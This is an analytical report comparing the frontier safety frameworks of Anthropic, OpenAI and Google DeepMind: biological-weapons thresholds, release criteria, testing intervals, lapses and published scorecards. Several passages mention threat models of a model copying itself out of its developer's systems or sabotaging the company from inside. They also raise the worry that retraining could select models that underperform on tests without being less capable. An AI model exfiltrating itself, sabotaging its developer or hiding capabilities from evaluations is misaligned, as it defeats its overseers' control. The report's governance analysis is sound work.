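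The December 2025 edition quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's version is still current, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced theirs, so a comparison based on these quotations describes the frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025.

### Which biological-weapons threshold comes first

All three companies set a threshold for models that help people make biological weapons. Anthropic and Google DeepMind group these with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), while OpenAI groups them only with chemical weapons.

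| | Anthropic (CBRN-3) | OpenAI (High) | Google DeepMind (CBRN uplift level 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What they do with it | Create or obtain CBRN weapons, and deploy them | Create known biological or chemical threats | Cause harm in certain "reference scenarios" |
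| How much help counts | Enough to "significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to do it | Enough for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Compared with what | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |

"Counterfactual" assistance is help that a person couldn't have got without the model. To measure it, a company has to choose a baseline, meaning what the person would otherwise have used. All three companies chose a fixed baseline, which is stricter than comparing a model with whatever is available today. If each new model were compared only with the last, the danger could grow in small steps without any model reaching the threshold.

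An older baseline makes a threshold easier to reach, because the new model is compared with weaker tools. Suppose novices can complete 20% of a harmless practice task with the tools of 2021, 30% with those of 2023 and 60% with a new model. The model adds 40 percentage points over OpenAI's 2021 baseline and 30 over Anthropic's 2023 baseline. If both companies set the threshold at 35 points, the model would meet only OpenAI's. Neither framework gives such a figure, and the real difference may be small. It depends partly on whether "2023-level online resources" include the chatbots of that year, which Anthropic doesn't specify.

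Google DeepMind's threshold might also be reached early because it defines attackers by their resources instead of their skills. A trained microbiologist with little money could count as a "low to medium resourced" actor, but would not be a novice under OpenAI's framework and would have more expertise than Anthropic assumes. But Google DeepMind also requires the model's help to add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a model might stay below the threshold if the company thought hardly anyone would try to use it to cause that harm.

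Anthropic's policy is carefully written, but it defines its own threshold in two ways. In the main table of version 2.2, the model has to help people make or obtain weapons "and deploy" them. The wording in the appendix is "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them, so help with any one of these would be enough. A model that was very good at laboratory work but no use for spreading a pathogen would meet the appendix's definition but arguably not the table's. Anthropic describes the appendix as the detailed version, so it presumably takes priority.

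Judging by the definitions alone, a model may well reach OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds before Anthropic's. But Anthropic had a stricter rule for doubtful cases. If it couldn't show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, and may conclude that a model hasn't reached the High threshold if the model stays below certain scores on automated tests. At Google DeepMind, an early-warning alert leads first to a closer assessment. Since nobody can test the real danger directly, many cases will be doubtful, so Anthropic's rule probably matters more than the choice between 2021 and 2023.

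Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under this rule in May 2025. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI still only expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High. These dates show that the rule's treatment of doubt had practical consequences, but they don't prove that the rule was stricter, because the companies were testing different models.

Google DeepMind may act earlier now than it did then. In version 3.1 of its framework, it added a lower "Tracked Capability Level" for CBRN risks, which covers harm that is significant but less than severe.

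### Whether an outsider could check the thresholds

Anthropic's appendix nearly describes an experiment, in which one group would have full access to the model and another would have the online resources of 2023. Both groups would have funding and up to a year, but would start without specialized expertise. An outsider checking the threshold would therefore know roughly what to compare, which is more than the other two companies provide.

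The outsider would still have trouble running the experiment. It would require a version of the model without its safeguards, a reconstruction of the internet as it was in 2023, and perhaps a year of the participants' time. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that the comparison is "hard to make in practice" and was meant to clarify the concept. Even a perfect experiment would not show whether the model's help was "significant", because Anthropic gave no figure for how much help that meant.

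Anthropic filled part of this gap with a list of specific capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, but it kept the list confidential. It had good reason to, since a public list of the most worrying capabilities could help an attacker. Anthropic planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An institute with the list could check Anthropic's decision much more closely than the public could.

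OpenAI describes its tests in more detail than its threshold. The tests cover five stages in making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to release, and include questions about fixing laboratory problems. For its automated tests, OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Someone with the results and those scores could check this step but not the conclusion, because OpenAI combines the scores with "holistic judgment" about all the evidence.

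Google DeepMind's threshold is the hardest of the three to check. Version 3.0 doesn't describe the reference scenarios, and an outsider would have to estimate how much harm each one might cause with and without the model. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called such estimates "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data, and drew partly on its own experts' judgment.

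The August 2024 edition of *Common Elements* shows that Google DeepMind then had a clearer threshold than Anthropic, whose original one IAPS had criticized as vague. Google DeepMind's threshold applied to a model that could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. Over the next year, Anthropic specified the attacker, the baseline and the time available, while Google DeepMind replaced its non-expert criterion with a calculation of expected harm.

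OpenAI's threshold changed too. In 2023, a model also counted as High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. Under version 2, help for experts counts only at the Critical level, and the new threat has to be "highly dangerous". A model that helped experts create a new but less dangerous threat would have been High under the old rule but might now reach neither level.

None of the three companies has a rule as easy to check as the two that METR quotes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the questions it is supposed to refuse in xAI's internal set on biology and chemistry. It must also give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with the questions could verify the results in a day. But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, and a low rate of answers on a fixed set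 of questions doesn't show that determined attackers will fail. Google DeepMind's threshold is much harder to verify, but it at least concerns the harm people want to prevent.

### Anthropic's seven criteria for release

Once a model reached CBRN-3, Anthropic had to meet its ASL-3 standards for deployment and security. The deployment standard required protection against "persistent attempts to misuse" the model's dangerous abilities. Version 2.2 listed seven criteria for showing this, most of which left something to the company's judgment.

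| Criterion | What Anthropic had to do | Words that leave a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | Map the ways an attacker could misuse the model | "compelling case", "sufficiently mapped out" |
| Defense in depth | Build several layers of protection | Number and strength of layers not stated |
| Red-teaming | Show through simulated attacks that realistic attackers won't reliably get very dangerous help | "highly unlikely", "consistently", "greatly increases" |
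| Rapid remediation | Find and fix successful attacks | "promptly enough", "meaningfully" |
| Monitoring | Decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable, then review it | "accepted risk range", "reasonable cadence" |
| Trusted users | Set rules for giving some users a version with fewer safeguards | "sufficient combination" of other controls |
| Third-party environments | Document how the model meets the other criteria when a partner company runs it | Depends on the other six |

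The red-teaming criterion seems the most demanding, because it requires evidence from people trying to break the safeguards. But Anthropic declined to specify how many hours these testers should spend, how much access they should have or what result would count as a failure. It explained that a sensible pass mark depends on the other protections. This is reasonable, since a company that can spot and block a jailbreak within an hour can tolerate more jailbreaks than one that takes a month. Without a pass mark set in advance, though, Anthropic could decide what counted as a pass after seeing the results.

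The 2023 policy listed particular technical and operational safeguards. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced these with criteria that specify outcomes, so that it could adapt as it learned more. IAPS had praised the company for committing to results, and a fixed list of measures can become outdated or encourage a company to install a filter that doesn't work. However, outsiders can much more easily see whether a company has a filter than whether it has made attacks "highly unlikely" to succeed. Anthropic's safeguards became harder to verify between 2023 and 2025, even though its threshold became more specific.

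### OpenAI's efficacy thresholds and Google DeepMind's safety case

OpenAI first identifies how a particular release could lead to severe harm. It chooses safeguards against each path to harm, then decides how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what "efficacy threshold" the safeguard has to meet. Possible measures include how much effort testers need to get past the model's refusals, how long OpenAI takes to block a known jailbreak, and whether a banned user can open many new accounts without detection. OpenAI says these examples are not "a definitive checklist".

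On this point, OpenAI's requirement is more exact than Anthropic's was, because every safeguard needs its own threshold. But OpenAI chooses the thresholds itself, and its framework gives no numbers for them. A filter that stops 97 of 100 test attacks would pass with a threshold of 95 and fail with one of 99. OpenAI also doesn't explicitly promise to set the threshold before it sees the result, whereas Anthropic's monitoring criterion required the company to specify its evidence in advance.

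Even if the safeguards meet every efficacy threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group must still judge whether together they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI may release the model.

OpenAI's 2023 framework had a simpler test. The company would rerun its capability evaluations with the safeguards in place to see whether the model had fallen to the "medium" rating required for release. OpenAI dropped this method in version 2, calling it "flawed". That was probably right, since a model can refuse every question in a standard test and still answer when someone uses a jailbreak. But the old rule had a defined passing score, which the "sufficiently minimize" standard lacks.

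Google DeepMind relies on safety cases, which it introduced in version 2.0 of its framework as part of a more rigorous process (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under version 3.0, "the appropriate governance function" must find that the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to an "acceptable level".

The text around this standard is very flexible. Google DeepMind lists safeguards that it "may include", such as monitoring, user verification and rewards for people who report flaws, and factors that the safety case "could take into account", such as how widely it will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. One passage is close to circular. It allows the company to deem a risk acceptable if safeguards have brought it to an appropriate level, which depends partly on whether they have reduced it to "an acceptable level". Version 3.1 removes the circular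 wording but keeps "acceptable level" as the standard. Like version 3.0, it says that the company's assessments will often involve some "subjective analysis".

### One test result under the three procedures

Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards and find one jailbreak, which gets useful answers to a third of their dangerous questions. The company blocks it in two days.

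Anthropic would have had to decide whether success on a third of the questions was "consistent", whether the answers "greatly" increased an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe, and whether two days was prompt enough. OpenAI would compare the results with thresholds it had chosen, then judge the overall risk. Google DeepMind would discuss the jailbreak in its safety case and might point out that the planned release was small. Each company could either release the model or refuse to without clearly breaking its own rules.

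The procedures would differ more if the company had no plan for monitoring the model after release. Anthropic would have failed one of its seven criteria, and anyone who could read its internal report would notice. OpenAI's framework lets it address a threat with "one or more" kinds of protection, so it could argue that monitoring was unnecessary because the model's refusals were strong enough or because only trusted customers would have access. Google DeepMind's framework lists monitoring only as a measure the company may use. Anthropic's criteria also required it to consider models that run on a partner's systems, and neither rival has an equivalent clause. The extra detail therefore constrained Anthropic by preventing it from skipping a subject.

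The frameworks' rules on protecting model weights specify different things. Anthropic named the attackers that its security had to withstand, including criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies. It excluded state programs that specifically targeted the company, as well as about ten other groups with similar resources. It expected roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on this security. OpenAI listed practices, such as having security staff on call around the clock and requiring several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure. An auditor could confirm most of these practices in a few days, but finding out whether Anthropic could stop a corporate spy would take a serious simulated attack. Google DeepMind recommended a level on RAND's security scale, but allowed itself to accept any other level it judged "adequate".

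### What Anthropic's detail left to its leaders

Version 2.2 specified what Anthropic's staff should compare a model with, what to do when the evidence was unclear, and which subjects to cover before release. Critics could use these rules to ask precise questions that the company would have found awkward to leave unanswered. But the policy usually used adjectives where it needed amounts. It didn't specify how much help was significant, how often an attack could succeed, or how much risk was acceptable once all seven criteria were met. In 2023, METR had asked for "specific observations" that would show a model was too dangerous, and by that standard Anthropic's public threshold was still incomplete.

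The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, set these amounts. They made the "ultimate determination" on whether a model was below the threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. If the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would try to clarify the wording in the next update and would follow either officer's judgment, so people who had to comply with the policy could also decide what it meant.

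## Testing intervals and deadlines, and what happened when they fell due

Most of the clauses METR collected depend on adjectives, but each company's first framework also had a few rules with numbers or dates. These rules are the easiest to compare for strictness, since testing a model after every doubling of training effort is clearly more demanding than testing it after every quadrupling. A deadline also arrives whether or not the company is ready, so these rules offer some evidence of what Anthropic and its rivals did when an exact promise became awkward.

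### Testing at every doubling or every quadrupling

A company that tests only finished models may discover a dangerous ability months after the model acquired it. The first frameworks therefore set testing points by effective compute, a measure of training effort that combines computing power and improvements in algorithms. If a company doubles its computing power and its algorithms become twice as efficient, its effective compute rises fourfold.

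In 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI aimed to test at every twofold increase. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, compared the first two rules in feedback to OpenAI and much preferred OpenAI's. Researchers had found that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. SaferAI thought another ability could plausibly change a model's risks over a threefold increase or less. If a company tested only at every fourfold increase, the whole change could happen between tests.

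Suppose a company spends six months training a model with 16 times the effective compute of the last one it tested, and uses its computing power at a steady rate.

| Increase over the last tested model | Point in training | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's compute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Week 3 | Test | |
| 4 times | Week 6 or 7 | Test | Test |
| 8 times | Week 13 | Test | |
| 16 times | Week 26 | Test | Test |

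OpenAI would test four times, Anthropic twice and Google DeepMind once. Anthropic's two tests would be four and a half months apart. Its three-month rule would add a test between them if the rule applied during training, but a commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that the company had never made clear whether it did.

If the same 16-fold increase took two years, OpenAI would still test four times, but Anthropic's calendar would require eight tests. The two rules require about the same number of tests when effective compute doubles every three months, which is close to what was happening. Anthropic later estimated that the computing power used for leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018 and the efficiency of algorithms 2.8-fold, which together make about 12-fold growth a year. At that pace OpenAI would test about 3.6 times a year. If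 improvements made after training also count, growth is about 35-fold a year and OpenAI would test about five times. Anthropic would test at least four times in either case. These are industry averages, and effective compute grows much faster during a single training run, but the difference between "2x" and "4x" was smaller than it looks.

Anthropic also had a safety buffer, as it intended its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from real danger. In the worst case, a model would score just below the warning level at one test and its effective compute would grow fourfold before the next, which would still leave a margin of 1.5 times (6 ÷ 4). That answers SaferAI's objection if abilities improve gradually, but not if one appears suddenly, because the earlier test would give no warning.

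### What reviewers preferred in each text

SaferAI's other reasons for preferring OpenAI's framework mostly concerned organization. OpenAI planned safety drills, had a dedicated team to oversee the technical work, and let its board reverse the chief executive's decisions. It also planned to look for unknown risks and to forecast how risks would grow with scale, so that it could avoid training a dangerous model. SaferAI wanted OpenAI to copy Anthropic's promise to publish test results, and also its three-month rule, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

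It also argued that OpenAI's thresholds were far too high. It objected that OpenAI could train a model able to help an undergraduate make a bioweapon under the company's existing security, and proposed "military-level" security for any model rated High.

OpenAI hadn't explained how it would bring a model back below a threshold. The naive method would be to return to an earlier point in the training run, change something such as the mix of data, and repeat until the model passed. SaferAI worried that this would select for models that do badly on the tests without being less capable. A model just under every threshold might also be more dangerous than one slightly over a single threshold. Both concerns apply to any framework with a pass mark.

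The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, divided its praise more evenly in *Scaling AI Safely*, written for the US standards agency NIST when only Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks. It found Anthropic's tests for autonomy "impressively detailed", with clearly defined tasks, but its tests for misuse much less so. It liked Anthropic's promise to publish results, which OpenAI had not made for its scorecards. OpenAI's framework covered more risks, including persuasion and risks not yet identified.

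The Federation's main criticism was that both texts were too vague and not cautious enough. It made the same complaint as IAPS about Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold, and it found OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance" just as open to dispute. One of OpenAI's Critical thresholds described a model that could copy itself out of the company's systems under current security. The Federation pointed out that the company's other safeguards might be useless by the time a model could do this, so it would be safer never to train a model that came close. Anthropic's ASL-3 security was meant to make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states, but the Federation thought it should make theft unlikely for states too.

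The Federation saw a danger in exact rules, because a developer might follow outdated ones instead of using its judgment. It still wanted companies to quantify their thresholds as far as the science allowed.

### What became of the numbers

Anthropic removed or loosened most of its figures in October 2024, when it published version 2.0.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
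| Compute trigger | Every fourfold increase | Every fourfold increase, measured on tests in risky domains |
| Calendar trigger | Three months | Six months of accumulated improvements |
| Safety buffer | Sixfold | Informal forecasts |
| Effort to bring out a model's abilities | Techniques costing up to 1% of training | Whatever a realistic attacker could manage |
| Autonomy tests | Passing half the tasks triggers ASL-3 | A new checkpoint triggers further tests |
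| Expert attacks on safeguards | At least "many dozens of hours" per topic | No figure |
| Fixing a dangerous jailbreak | For example, within half the time an attacker would need to cause a catastrophe | "Promptly enough" |
| Keeping records of use | At least 30 days | As long as necessary |

Anthropic said it made the main changes because testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, and because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It had also concluded that a model that passed the old autonomy tests, which the Federation of American Scientists had singled out for praise, wouldn't need ASL-3 safeguards.

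The reasons are plausible, and Anthropic strengthened the policy elsewhere, notably by requiring its staff to show that a model was below a threshold rather than assume it. But almost every change to a figure left outsiders with less to check. The new version did set a target of finishing the tests "ideally" within about a month of the trigger. The old rule allowed at most three months between completed rounds of tests, whereas under the new one seven months would be normal for a model that had not grown much.

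Even that limit was not firm, because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a model had reached the trigger. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the new version, called this word "problematic" and argued for a commitment to a full assessment at least every six months.

Nobody outside Anthropic could calculate the compute figure, which was a further weakness. The company planned to measure effective compute by a model's performance on a weighted mix of datasets, but it described this as an open research question and reserved the right to switch to another measure. An outsider would need the company's data and weights to know whether a model's effective compute had grown 3.9 or 4.1 times.

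Google DeepMind and OpenAI also dropped their numerical testing intervals. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version replaced the sixfold interval with an intention to test its most powerful models "regularly". In April 2025, after sixteen months, OpenAI dropped its twofold trigger, which SaferAI had called the wiser rule "if they're able to stick to it". OpenAI instead applied its framework to new or updated deployments that had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. Anthropic's compute trigger had been less demanding than OpenAI's, but Anthropic kept it for the rest of 2025.

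Version 3.0 brought back a deadline of three to six months, but for a different task. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report at that interval, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The report has to cover all the models Anthropic has released, and those it uses only internally if it decides that they add significant risk. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic meets this deadline, which they could never do with the compute trigger. But regular reports don't ensure that a company tests a model at any particular point in its training.

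### The evaluation that was three days late

When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it also reviewed its compliance with the first version and found that it had not met "the full letter" of some requirements. It admitted, in text reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' published terms and policies, that the latest evaluations "were completed 3 days later than the 3-month interval". Anthropic also reported shortcomings in its testing methods and in how it had assessed the safety buffer. It judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

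It was almost certainly right about the three days, since a delay of about 3% in a three-month schedule has no obvious effect on safety. One reader's comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* suggested the delay happened because the old rule seemed to require each round of tests to be finished within three months of the last, which is awkward for a company that doesn't know how long the next round will take. The reader thought it reasonable to specify when testing starts instead.

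The sixfold buffer matters more than the three-day delay. Anthropic could easily check whether it had met a deadline, but to know whether its tests were triggered at one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute, it had to know what that level was. Its explanation for dropping the buffer amounts to an admission that it didn't. Anthropic therefore could not reliably tell whether it was keeping one of the most exact commitments in any of the first frameworks.

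Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have noticed either lapse before the company reported it. Because the rule was precise, Anthropic's own reviewers had little room to call a late test on time, and the company chose to publish what they found. The same delay would not have violated OpenAI's framework, which had no three-month rule.

### The promise to define ASL-4 first

In 2023, Anthropic defined its safeguards only up to ASL-3, saying that rules for much more capable models would soon be out of date. To stay one level ahead, it promised to define the capabilities that would make a model ASL-4, and the tests that would warn of them, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It explained that "before training" meant before continuing to train a model that had set off the ASL-3 tests.

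The promise would have come due with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. But Anthropic had already dropped the promise in version 2.1 of the policy, dated 31 March. It wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

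On the day of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but said the original promise had also covered detailed warning-sign tests, which the policy still lacked.

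The successive versions of the policy partly support both accounts. Anthropic did redefine the levels in the October 2024 version, but it still promised there to add the ASL-4 thresholds and to test any ASL-3 model against them before release. It explicitly dropped the older promise in March 2025, 52 days before it released Opus 4.

Anthropic did much of what it had promised. Version 2.1 set a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states, and another for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic expected both to require at least some ASL-4 safeguards. It also announced that it had ruled out the need for the ASL-4 Standard for Opus 4, so it must have had some way of testing whether a model needed it. Its policy did not include a protocol for those tests, and left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future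 update". But the 2023 promise covered capabilities and tests, and did not clearly require finished safeguards by this date.

So the charge that Anthropic had no definition of ASL-4 was too strong, but Anthropic did withdraw a dated promise shortly before the date arrived. Its stated reason is fair, since a model may be close to a dangerous level in biology and nowhere near one in AI research. But Anthropic could have kept a separate deadline for each threshold, so that reason doesn't explain why it needed to drop the deadline altogether.

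Obsolete also complained that the change was hard to find. Anthropic had recorded the promise's withdrawal in the changelog at the end of the policy and in a marked-up copy, but not in the summary on its version history page. Obsolete's article at first missed those two records and was corrected after publication.

### A narrower security standard, eight days before release

Anthropic changed another ASL-3 rule on 14 May, when version 2.2 removed "sophisticated" insiders from the threats its security had to withstand.

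Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as one who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so a brilliant hacker in the sales department without such access would not count as sophisticated. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the people the standard protected against, and Anthropic explained only in a footnote that this excluded the employees best placed to steal a model.

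How much this relaxed the standard depends on how many people have such access. Suppose Anthropic had 1,000 employees, and 300 of them worked with these systems or could ask to. Under the previous wording, it had to control most of the risk from all 1,000, apart from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Under the new wording, it could leave out the 300. Anthropic wrote that a "relatively small number" of employees might be capable of theft, but gave no figure.

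Anthropic based its explanation on its threat models. A model that helps novices make weapons is dangerous mainly because large numbers of people could use it without safeguards, and Anthropic thought a jailbreak that works on almost any question was more likely to allow this than theft of the model. For models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, it worried more about the model sabotaging the company from inside than about anyone stealing it.

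Anthropic's first argument is reasonable if a thief keeps the model private, but weaker if the thief sells it or posts it online, where anyone could use it without safeguards. The standard still covered organized criminals and corporate spies, and bribing an employee with access would be one of the simplest ways for them to steal a model. Anthropic's second argument doesn't account for the risk that a stolen model capable of AI research could help a less careful developer catch up.

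The rule had been getting narrower for some time. In 2023, Anthropic wanted stealing an ASL-3 model to involve "significant expense" even for states. Version 2.0 put state programs that specifically targeted the company out of scope, and version 2.2 also excluded insiders with access. The Federation of American Scientists had asked for a broader rule.

Anthropic made this change eight days before it first applied the standard to a released model, which raises the suspicion that it could not meet the old rule. The published documents don't settle whether it could. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing ASL-3 measures before it needed them because it expected upcoming models to reach the threshold. The policy also let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Anthropic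 could therefore have complied throughout, or it could have found a gap and changed the rule. Only someone with access to its security records could tell which, and Anthropic published no independent audit that would settle it.

The same release contains the best evidence that the policy had an effect. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company applied the stronger safeguards under its rule for doubtful cases. Anthropic had narrowed these safeguards just before they fell due, but it still applied them to a model that might not have needed them.

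### Late reports and shorter tests at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind and OpenAI faced complaints about timing that same spring, but critics had few dates in their frameworks to hold them to.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's tests and limitations. It published the card about three weeks later, and Obsolete described the first version as "light on details". Google said the card was missing at launch because the release was experimental. But people were already using the model, and calling it experimental didn't reduce what it could do for them.

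Anthropic's more detailed policy was also stricter than Google DeepMind's about when to publish test results. Google DeepMind's framework set no deadline, so the delay didn't violate it. The same delay would have violated Anthropic's policy, because since October 2024 Anthropic had promised to publish summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards "when we deploy a model".

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, according to Obsolete's summary, that the time for safety testing at OpenAI had shrunk from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. This could well be true of question sets that a computer can mark, but is harder to believe of tests in which experts spend weeks looking for dangerous abilities.

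OpenAI's twofold trigger was of little use to critics here, because it specified when to test but not for how long. A company could have met it with one afternoon of testing at each doubling. Anthropic had faced the same trade-off between frequent and thorough tests, and had resolved it by doubling its testing interval.

Also in April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its name for a safety report. OpenAI said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. Whether that description was fair depends on the definition of "frontier", which OpenAI decided for itself.

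### Whether exact promises were kept more often

These episodes can't show which company kept a larger share of its promises. A company that breaks two of ten dated promises has two known failures, while one that promises to test "regularly" may have none despite testing far less, because nobody can show that it broke its promise. Anthropic made more promises that outsiders could see it break. There is no public record of whether OpenAI tested at every doubling while its rule was in force, so its record on this may look clean only because nobody could check it.

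Exact wording clearly made changes easier to detect. Critics could compare the 2023 promise about ASL-4 with the 2025 text and see that the promise was gone. But they depended on Anthropic's record-keeping. The company itself reported the late evaluation, and its changelogs explained why it dropped the ASL-4 promise and narrowed the security standard. If it had replaced equally exact rules without comment, outsiders would have found the changes harder to detect.

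Obsolete noted that breaking the policy carried no penalty beyond damage to Anthropic's reputation. The spokesperson objected to the suggestion that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, because the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable. A policy team could not have skipped this procedure, but the board approved two revisions within 44 days of each other in the run-up to Opus 4, and each removed or narrowed something that the release would have tested.

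No public evidence shows that any of the numerical rules delayed a model. The one rule that demonstrably burdened Anthropic had no number in it and required the stronger safeguards in doubtful cases. That rule triggered the ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic later wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the standard "did prove feasible".

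## Scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and who makes the final decision

A few dated promises aren't enough to determine which framework is more detailed overall. SaferAI, the non-profit that had preferred OpenAI's testing interval to Anthropic's, later tried to measure this by scoring all twelve published frameworks on the same 65 criteria. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, ranked Anthropic first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Google DeepMind fifth with 20%. The median was 18%.

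Anthropic led by one point because of its rules on governance, which cover who makes decisions, who advises the decision-makers and who checks what they did. These rules matter more than their share of the text suggests, because whoever makes the final decision also decides what words like "acceptable" mean in practice.

### What the 65 criteria measure

SaferAI took its criteria from a risk management framework whose first author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. That framework adapts practices from nuclear power, aviation and other high-risk industries. A company following it would first state its risk tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm that it will accept. It would then choose measurable thresholds for the model's danger and for its safeguards, and explain why the two together keep the risk within the tolerance. For example, it might promise that if novices using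 a model can finish 40% of a harmless practice task, fewer than 1 in 100 attempts to get past the model's safeguards will succeed.

The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers tolerances and thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards, tests and monitoring. Risk governance covers decisions, audits, oversight and reporting.

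Each framework scored between 0% and 100% on each criterion. A bare mention earned 10%, a partial treatment 25% and a substantial one 75%. The researchers gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will", because one purpose of a framework is to let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger appears. One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. SaferAI published its reasons for each score.

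SaferAI meant the standard to be aspirational, and a company that copied the best clause from any framework on every criterion would have scored only 54%. Anthropic's 34% therefore doesn't mean it was doing a third of what was possible. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%.

The study is a limited guide to strictness because it records whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good or whether the company keeps it. A company could score well for defining a threshold and still set it so high that dangerous models stay below it. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

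SaferAI also ignored everything a company had published outside its framework. It gave Anthropic 0% on the criterion of having a committee of managers in charge of risk, although Anthropic had announced plans in October 2024 for an "Executive Risk Council" to oversee its security programs. Those plans appeared only in the non-binding descriptions published alongside its policy. SaferAI had good reason to exclude them, since a company can abandon a plan it never committed to, but a low score may only mean that a company described a measure elsewhere.

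This partly explains why rankings differ. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while broader scorecards have put Google DeepMind well ahead, because they also count things like research and test reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for instance, credited Anthropic for the quality of its evaluations and for publishing the instructions it gives its models.

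### Anthropic's one-point lead

The overall scores are averages of the four groups, so anyone can recalculate them with a different balance.

| | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 23% |
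| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 16% |

Without the governance criteria, OpenAI leads Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and Google DeepMind rises from fifth place to joint third. SaferAI weighted the four groups of criteria equally, which is reasonable, but OpenAI would have come first if governance had counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%.

Small changes within a group could also reverse the order. If the 20 governance criteria all had the same weight, raising one score from 50% to 75% would add about 0.3 points to the total (25 ÷ 20 ÷ 4). Four such changes in OpenAI's favor would have put it ahead. The actual weights vary, but SaferAI acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree about individual scores, so it is fairest to call the two companies level.

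The scores for individual criteria show where each framework was precise. OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic for describing what its safeguards against misuse must achieve (75% to 50%) and how its testers try to bring out a model's full abilities (90% to 75%). SaferAI also praised OpenAI for setting a numerical threshold for AI that improves itself. A model would reach it by letting OpenAI make an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time comparable progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

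Google DeepMind was more precise than Anthropic or OpenAI about how secure its model weights should be. It scored 75% because it names a level on RAND's security scale for each threshold and gives a reason, while OpenAI scored 10%.

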